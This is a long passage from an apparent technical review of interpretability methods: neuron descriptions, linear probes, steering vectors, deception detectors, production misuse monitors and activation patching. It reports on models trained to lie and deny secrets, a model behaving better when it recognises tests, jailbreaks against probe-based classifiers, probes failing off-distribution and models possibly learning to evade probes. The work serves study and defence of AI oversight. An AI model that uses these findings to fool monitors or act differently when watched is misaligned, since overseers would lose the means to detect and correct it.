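$$n_u = \text{SiLU}(h \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\,(h \cdot w^{\text{up}}_u)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs and approaches the input for large positive ones. The first term mostly determines whether the neuron is active. The second can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output direction to the residual stream or subtract it. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can respond to different things.

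From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

He warns against taking these numbers as precise. They depend on the cutoff below which a researcher ignores activations, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. His tools can also overstate how many jobs a neuron has. They gave the Titanic neuron "unrelated jobs" because they used only earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. He included an overall figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

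The 1.7% figure is the share of neurons that passed a scoring threshold, and the 90% figure is the share of poles that an audit judged to have one main job. The figures also come from different models and tools, so the rise from one to the other does not measure how much neurons have changed.

### Testing sparsity and prediction

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more formally in November. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

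A description based on strong activations would miss most of the model's computation if that computation depended on large numbers of weakly active neurons. To test this, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

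Next they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. That model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a description as broad as "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. A harder test is to simulate the neuron. The researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with predicted ones, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.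 The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus, much as feature visualisation does for images.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises this work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The post also recalls that mechanistic interpretability set out to explain and anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations. Accurate predictions on ordinary text don't establish that a description will hold there, and the BERT illusion is a reason for caution.

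### Objections and further measurements

Several researchers think the essay claims too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

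The sparsity result also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, for example. The number needed still rises, because the total number of neurons grows faster than the share falls.

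| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even in the model Goodfire tested, the share of neurons kept depends on how one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model. These measurements test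 sparsity, not meaning, so they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. But they show that a complete account of one token in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is easy to interpret.

Cammarata's claim about neurons is also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer near full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons.

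One of her reasons is that the stream needs compression much more. GPT-J's stream, for example, has 4,096 dimensions and has to carry the output of 28 MLP layers with 16,384 neurons each. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. Finally, she points to evidence from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. It found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons. If she is right, researchers may be able to read neurons directly but still need other tools to separate what the stream carries.

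Some neurons look polysemantic only because descriptions of them cover their inputs but not their outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

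Goodfire has begun to study such combinations. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group of six makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, but removing all six substantially changes most predictions. The predictions stay largely the same when 86,006 neurons in the six layers containing the group are switched off, leaving only the group and four other neurons. Each of those four is among the most influential neurons on more than 20% of all prompts.

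Across varied text, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations that no small group of neurons carries out, or the search may have failed to find the right groups.

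## Linear probes and steering vectors

A researcher who already knows which property to look for, such as whether a request is harmful, can search for it directly instead of describing neurons one by one. A simple calculation on examples with and without the property finds a direction in activation space that separates them. A linear probe measures activations along this direction to detect the property. The same direction can also be used as a steering vector, which is added to the activations to change what the model does.

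### Two ways to find a direction

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. For an activation vector $h$ it outputs the probability

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the others, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher must also choose a layer and a way of combining tokens, such as averaging over the whole text or reading only the last token.

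Difference in means needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the examples without the property from the average of those with it:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

As a detector, it scores a new input by $v \cdot h$. To steer, the researcher changes the activations while the model runs:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the property.

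The direction that detects a property best can be useless for steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Two harmful requests give (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The second number alone doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but it correlates with noise in the first. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the noise and gives 1 for both harmful requests and −1 for both harmless ones. The difference in means, (2, 0), ranks one harmful request below one harmless request, so its AUROC is only 0.75.

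Now suppose the model's tendency to refuse depends on the sum of the two numbers. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount, so the tendency to refuse doesn't change. Adding (2, 0) raises the sum by 2.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) looked for this split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found directions for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief), and tested them as both detectors and steering vectors. On data unlike the training data, logistic regression gave the best detectors of deception and high stakes, and difference in means gave the best steering vectors.

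To measure steering, Bajwa and Poesio asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. A score of 0 means that steering didn't change the answer, and 1 means that it moved the answer by the full gap between the answers for typical transcripts without and with the behaviour. For high stakes, at the greatest steering strength, the difference-in-means vector scored 1.34 on real conversations and the logistic vector scored 0.32. Layer 20 was best for detecting high stakes, while layers 6 to 10 were best for steering. The layers were chosen using difference in means, which slightly favours that method.

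The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which may be due more to the dataset than to the behaviour. The replies in that dataset differed mostly in their last words, so averaging over whole replies diluted the directions.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe with high accuracy can extract the property from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses the property. A flexible enough probe may also have learned the task by itself.

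In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called a control task. To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels have nothing to do with what the network learned, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

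$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success could come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were often much more selective than probes with a hidden layer, with similar accuracy. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, although a linear probe will miss information that the network stores non-linearly.

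Selectivity says nothing about use, so researchers also run erasure tests. They remove the probe's direction from the activations,

$$h \rightarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In the two-number example, erasing (1, −1) leaves the sum exactly as it was, so the model wasn't using the direction that classified perfectly. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this idea to BERT under the name amnesic probing. How accurately a probe could extract a property did not predict how much BERT's word predictions suffered without it.

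Erasing a direction may not fully remove the property, because other directions may still carry it. In the example, a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.75 after the erasure. Researchers therefore often erase several directions in turn, which damages the model more, and they need to compare that damage with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions.

A probe may also detect something that is obvious from the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly scored above 95%. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from datasets they had not been trained on.

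Wang and colleagues then rewrote the harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified 8 to 37% of these as harmless. Rephrasing the harmless versions raised this to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. The training data made this shortcut easy because the harmful and harmless examples came from different collections. The tests also used a fixed threshold, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from all the scores shifting together while the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but a probe deployed as trained would still make these errors.

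*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) examined whether monitors need the computation that produced the behaviour. The monitors were small sets of extra weights that processed the whole conversation inside the model, which made them much more flexible than linear probes. In one task, the monitors predicted whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers trained some monitors on the original run and others on reruns with a paraphrased prompt, altered chat formatting or an added system prompt.

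Monitors of the original runs always had the highest AUROC, but they beat the best rerun by at most 0.014. On Qwen3-14B, for example, the original scored 0.96, the reformatted version 0.95 and the paraphrase 0.88. The advantage was larger for prompts where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour, which are the cases where the text alone is the worst guide to that behaviour. So activations from the original run do add some information, but a high AUROC on ordinary examples is poor evidence that they do.

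### Detecting lies

Lies are a natural target for probes because a lie can read exactly like an honest answer. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B using pairs of prompts. One prompt told the model to be honest and the other told it to be deceptive. Both continued with the same true statement as the model's answer, so the probe had to use the effect of the instruction. Its AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed.

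How well the probe transfers depends on the kind of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained the same kind of probe on the smaller Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. AUROC was highest, at 0.984, in a game where the model is instructed to lie. It was lowest, at 0.374, where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned. There, the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies more often than the reverse.

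They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. The standard probe averaged 0.689 across the datasets, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, which is an upper bound rather than a fair estimate of performance.

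Probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore separate lies from honest answers within each dataset, but the direction that works for one kind of lie fails for another. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from shortcuts like those Wang and colleagues found. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes also did worse on data less similar to their training data. They scored 1.000 on the training format and 0.992 on a closely related test, but at most 0.706 on role-played lies with different wording.

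Tests with instructed lies don't show whether a probe would catch a model that had learned to lie in training. Testing that requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to repeat a falsehood may not qualify, because it may have come to believe the falsehood or may repeat it by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) therefore trained 13 models to reason openly about a secret and then deny it in their answers. One set of models believed that the user was female. These models used feminine grammar when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked about it.

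Cooney and colleagues tested Apollo's probe and two other detectors. For their own probe, Did-You-Lie, the model is asked whether it has just lied, and the probe is applied to the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The third detector used only the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions. The table gives the median results. On both measures, 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
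|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

When a model has been trained to lie, both probes still score lies above honest answers three times out of four. But Apollo's probe does barely better than chance when its threshold is set so that 1% of ordinary replies trigger it. Thresholds can also be wrong in easier settings. Apollo had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting an error in the released calibration code.

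The probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the secret about gender in a prompt, Apollo's probe still scored near chance, so it doesn't work for this style of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 in the same setting, which suggests that training the model to lie weakened that probe. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on trained-in lies, but this test favours it because the researchers kept only models whose secrets were visible in their reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, every detector was better at catching prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody has shown the same for lies learned in training.

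Asking the model a question before reading its activations is useful more generally. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that adding a prompt about the task improved probes, particularly when there was little training data or the test data differed from it.

### Monitoring deployed models

Probes have done better at spotting misuse, where the evidence is in the conversation and developers can label large amounts of it. They also need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token. Anthropic had earlier reported that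 linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a two-stage system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The system covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score is high, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

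The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but an exchange may turn harmful only near the end. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't raise an alarm, and weighted the highest-scoring positions most heavily in training. Both changes lowered the success rate of attacks, as did having the probe read every layer.

The system ran on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used roughly 40 times less computation than running a single large classifier on everything. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, people found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. These results are for the combined system, not the probe alone. The probe helps partly because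 its mistakes differ from the other classifier's, so averaging the two works better than averaging two separate text classifiers.

Google DeepMind has also put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of these probes, which are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average.

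Taking the highest running average instead cut the misses to 1.7%, but this probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The design chosen for further tests passes the activations through a small network, computes weighted averages in windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, and it flagged 11% of the harmless security conversations. When the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain were sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than with the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

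Probes can perform better with more training data and a memory. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to detect cyber misuse from the activations of Reflection AI's Beam model. They used over a million labelled pieces of conversation from automated attacks, real use and outside suppliers, some of them written by other models. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text, when both had thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, since Kimi K3 had no special training for the task.

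The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would reduce the share of attacks that succeed unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%, although at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. Text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates on single requests outside a longer conversation.

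Model size also seems to matter. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations with serious real-world consequences. According to Bajwa and Poesio, its probe with learned token weights had an AUROC of about 0.96 on one set of real conversations. Their own version, on an 8-billion-parameter model, reached 0.755. Model size is the most likely explanation for the gap, but the two studies differ in other ways too.

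A probe is fitted to one version of one model. Developers routinely compress and fine-tune models, which changes their activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether a fixed probe stays reliable after such changes. A model trained against a probe may also learn to evade it.

### How reliable steering is

Steering vectors often work on average but fail on many individual inputs. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested vectors for dozens of behaviours and found that the effect varied widely between inputs. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of inputs.

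Later work has looked for the cause. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the desired effect on average, all often had the opposite effect on single inputs, and none was clearly best. Steering worked better when the training examples agreed on a direction. If $d_i$ is the difference in activations for training pair $i$, and $v$ is the average of these differences, the agreement is

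$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0) with an agreement of 0.995. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average but an agreement of only 0.45, and (1, 0) describes neither well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that higher agreement also goes with fewer inputs that move the wrong way, and that the sizes of the differences matter much less. Agreement takes almost no time to compute, so it is worth checking before trying a vector.

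How well steering appears to work also depends on what is measured. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, steering changed how the model judged transcripts but had little effect on the text it wrote. On real conversations, the high-stakes vector moved the model's judgement by more than the full gap between classes, while ratings of its own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. One sycophancy vector moved the two measures in opposite directions. Sycophancy ratings of the replies rose from about 1 to above 9, while the model's judgement moved away from sycophancy. The text also became much less coherent. All the ratings came from a single language model, and nobody had checked them against human ratings.

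Prompting is the obvious baseline for steering, and it is hard to beat. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues tried to make four small models mention simple topics such as coffee or San Francisco. Steering vectors and probe directions could do this, but they often damaged the text, and prompting kept it more coherent. Results on AxBench, a benchmark that also covers sparse autoencoders, were similar.

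Steering is more interesting where a prompt can't achieve the same result. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes prompts that encourage or discourage it, and the vector is the difference in average activations between the two cases. Subtracting the vector from a finished model reduced the trait but could also reduce general ability. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the weights. The researchers also used the vectors to predict which training data would strengthen a trait.

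### Steering in a safety test

In 2025, Anthropic used steering to check its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Good behaviour in such a scenario may not carry over to real use. Telling the model that the scenario is real doesn't solve this, because the model may still treat it as a test.

The researchers found directions associated with the model recognising a test and suppressed them while the tests ran. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, though it remained comparable to or below that of earlier Claude models. So the original results probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but recognising tests did not explain all of its good behaviour.

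The size of the change is hard to interpret. A direction that separates tests from real conversations may also represent ordinary suspicion of harmful requests, and suppressing that suspicion could make a model behave worse in real use too. Adding any large vector can also disturb behaviour, so the effect is most informative when compared with that of random vectors of the same size.

### Choosing and checking a direction

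A linear probe is a good first filter for a property that a developer can label in advance, but a poor basis for a final decision. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a probe catches 93 of them and flags 5% of the rest. It flags about 50,000 exchanges in total, of which about one in 540 is harmful. That is acceptable if a second classifier reads the flagged exchanges, but not if the system blocks them.

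Anyone buying or relying on a probe should therefore ask what share of harmful cases it catches and what share of harmless ones it flags, at the threshold in use and on data from a source not used in training. They should ask the same of a text classifier. Only an intervention such as erasure or steering can support the claim that the model uses the information a probe detects.

Steering vectors are best suited to experiments and to changes that a prompt can't make reliably. Whether one is worth using depends not only on its average effect but also on the share of inputs for which it shifts the output the wrong way, its effect on text the model writes itself, how much it reduces coherence and general ability, and how well a prompt asking for the same change works.

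## Changing activations to find causes

Erasure and steering test a direction that a researcher has already found. Researchers can also start with interventions, changing one component after another to see which changes affect the answer.

### Patching one pair of prompts

Ablation is the simplest method. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the activation of one component, such as an attention head, and measures how much the output changes. The new value can be zero or the component's average activation over a dataset. The component may never produce either value in normal use, so some of the change in output may come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input.

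Activation patching avoids this by taking the new value from a run on another prompt. A standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so the right continuation is "John". The measure $m$ is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the softmax.

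Suppose $m$ is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the clean prompt again with one head's activation from the corrupted run, and $m$ falls to 1.5. The normalised effect is

$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{3 - 1.5}{3 - (-3)} = 0.25$$

Patching can also copy a clean activation into the corrupted run. If doing this for the head raises $m$ from −3 to 0, it recovers 3 of the 6 points, an effect of 0.5.

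Corrupting a component in a clean run (noising) and restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising) can give different results, because noising measures necessity and denoising measures sufficiency (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026, *Slaying the Hydra*). If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring one brings the whole answer back. If the answer depends on both heads, corrupting one destroys it and restoring only one doesn't help.

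### Estimating the effects with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. Testing every combination of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the single effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with activation $h_c$, the estimated change in $m$ is

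$$\Delta m \approx \left(h_c^{\text{corrupted}} - h_c^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_c}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

This first-order approximation assumes that $m$ changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one. It is therefore inaccurate where the output has levelled off, just as plain gradients are for inputs. Integrated gradients help here too, by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs.

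Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (2025), changes the gradients instead. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats each non-linear step in the backward pass as multiplication by a constant. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the rules for Llama models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They treat the attention weights, the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream, and the multiplier inside SiLU as constants. SiLU, for example, reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at an input of −1.28. The ordinary gradient there is zero, so no credit would flow back, but relevance patching passes credit back by treating SiLU at that point as multiplication by 0.22.

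RelP also halves the gradient at every product so that the credit given to the factors adds up to the output. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, the output is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 both times, or 12 in total. With the gradient halved, each factor gets 3.

Arora, Wu and colleagues tested RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has to choose "are" over "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and its circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The test sentences were simple templates, with only 40 held-out pairs for each type.

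### Finding circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. They can patch each connection separately because the input to each head or MLP is the sum of what earlier components added to the residual stream. They replace one component's term in that sum and leave the rest unchanged.

The best-known example is a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs IOI in GPT-2 small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found by hand in 2023. Early heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the final position and make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it. When the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the original score difference.

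ACDC, also from 2023, automates the search. It works backwards from the output, replacing the value of one connection at a time with its value from the corrupted run, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which is faster, applies the gradient formula to every connection and keeps those with the highest scores. EAP-IG does the same with averaged gradients.

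Researchers often score such methods by how well they recover circuits found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that its method did better on this test than ACDC and other methods on IOI, but worse than ACDC on the year task. Hand-found circuits may be incomplete, so networks with planted circuits give a cleaner test. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), missed connections made up 72% of EAP's errors on such networks and 75% of EAP-IG's. A component's absence from a circuit is therefore weaker evidence than its presence. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that these methods only locate components, and that working out what each one does still takes mostly human analysis.

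A circuit can matter for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. They defined each prompt's circuit as the top 10% of components, and the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. With heads and whole MLPs as the components, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of single neurons were specific to their tasks, with a gap in accuracy loss of 29.4 points, but only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit recurred across the task.

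The choice of method also affected the circuit found more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they shared divided by the number in either circuit. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Some of the overlap between tasks may be real, since models may reuse general-purpose parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs.

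### Problems with patching results

Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. When the prompts differ only in having "John gave" or "Mary gave", the model expects a name in both, so patching misses a head that detects this expectation. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over an unrelated one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) conclude in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. Researchers can address this by stating the comparison in their claims ("these heads decide between Mary and John") and checking whether the result holds with other corruptions.

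Other components can also compensate for a change. GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads, which take over when the main ones stop working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the main name movers had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they held downstream heads at their original values so that these could not respond, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

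Both results are correct. The first predicts what would happen if someone removed the heads, and the second is better evidence of which heads normally perform the task. But holding heads fixed does not always help. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held all eligible heads fixed during an automatic search, the search found worse circuits in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Their search method, JuntaLearner, can also patch sets of heads together. With one standard configuration per model, it did about as well as exact patching of single heads, and on Llama-3.1-8B it took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

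A correct patching result may still be a poor guide to editing. Hase and colleagues found that the effect of restoring a layer's activations did not predict which layer was best for overwriting a fact. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one kind, the restoring effects did help predict success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor. This is probably because patching shows where information passes during a normal run, while an edit only has to write a strong enough new answer into the residual stream before the later layers read it.

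One way around this is to search for the intervention. Arora, Acharya and colleagues looked for weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that would stop the model from refusing requests when reset to their values before instruction training. Resetting 1% of the weights was enough, and the model kept its other capabilities.

### Swapping part of an activation

A whole head or layer usually carries several pieces of information, so patching all of it can't show which piece mattered. Causal abstraction is a more precise test. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might implement, changes one variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change inside the network and checks whether the two outputs still agree.

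The algorithm carries a one when adding 17 + 25 but not when adding 30 + 47. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. If replacing part of the network's activations on the first sum with those from the second also produces 32, that is evidence that this part represents the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

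Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns which part to swap. Let $h_b$ be the activation on the first prompt (the base) and $h_s$ the activation on the second (the source). Let the rows of a matrix $A$ be a few directions of length one, at right angles to each other. The new activation is

$$h' = \pi h_s + (I - \pi)h_b, \qquad \pi = A^\top A$$

The matrix $\pi$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions, and $I - \pi$ picks out the rest. If $A$ contains only the direction (1, 0), swapping that part of a source (7, 1) into a base (2, 5) gives (7, 5). DAS adjusts the directions by gradient descent until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

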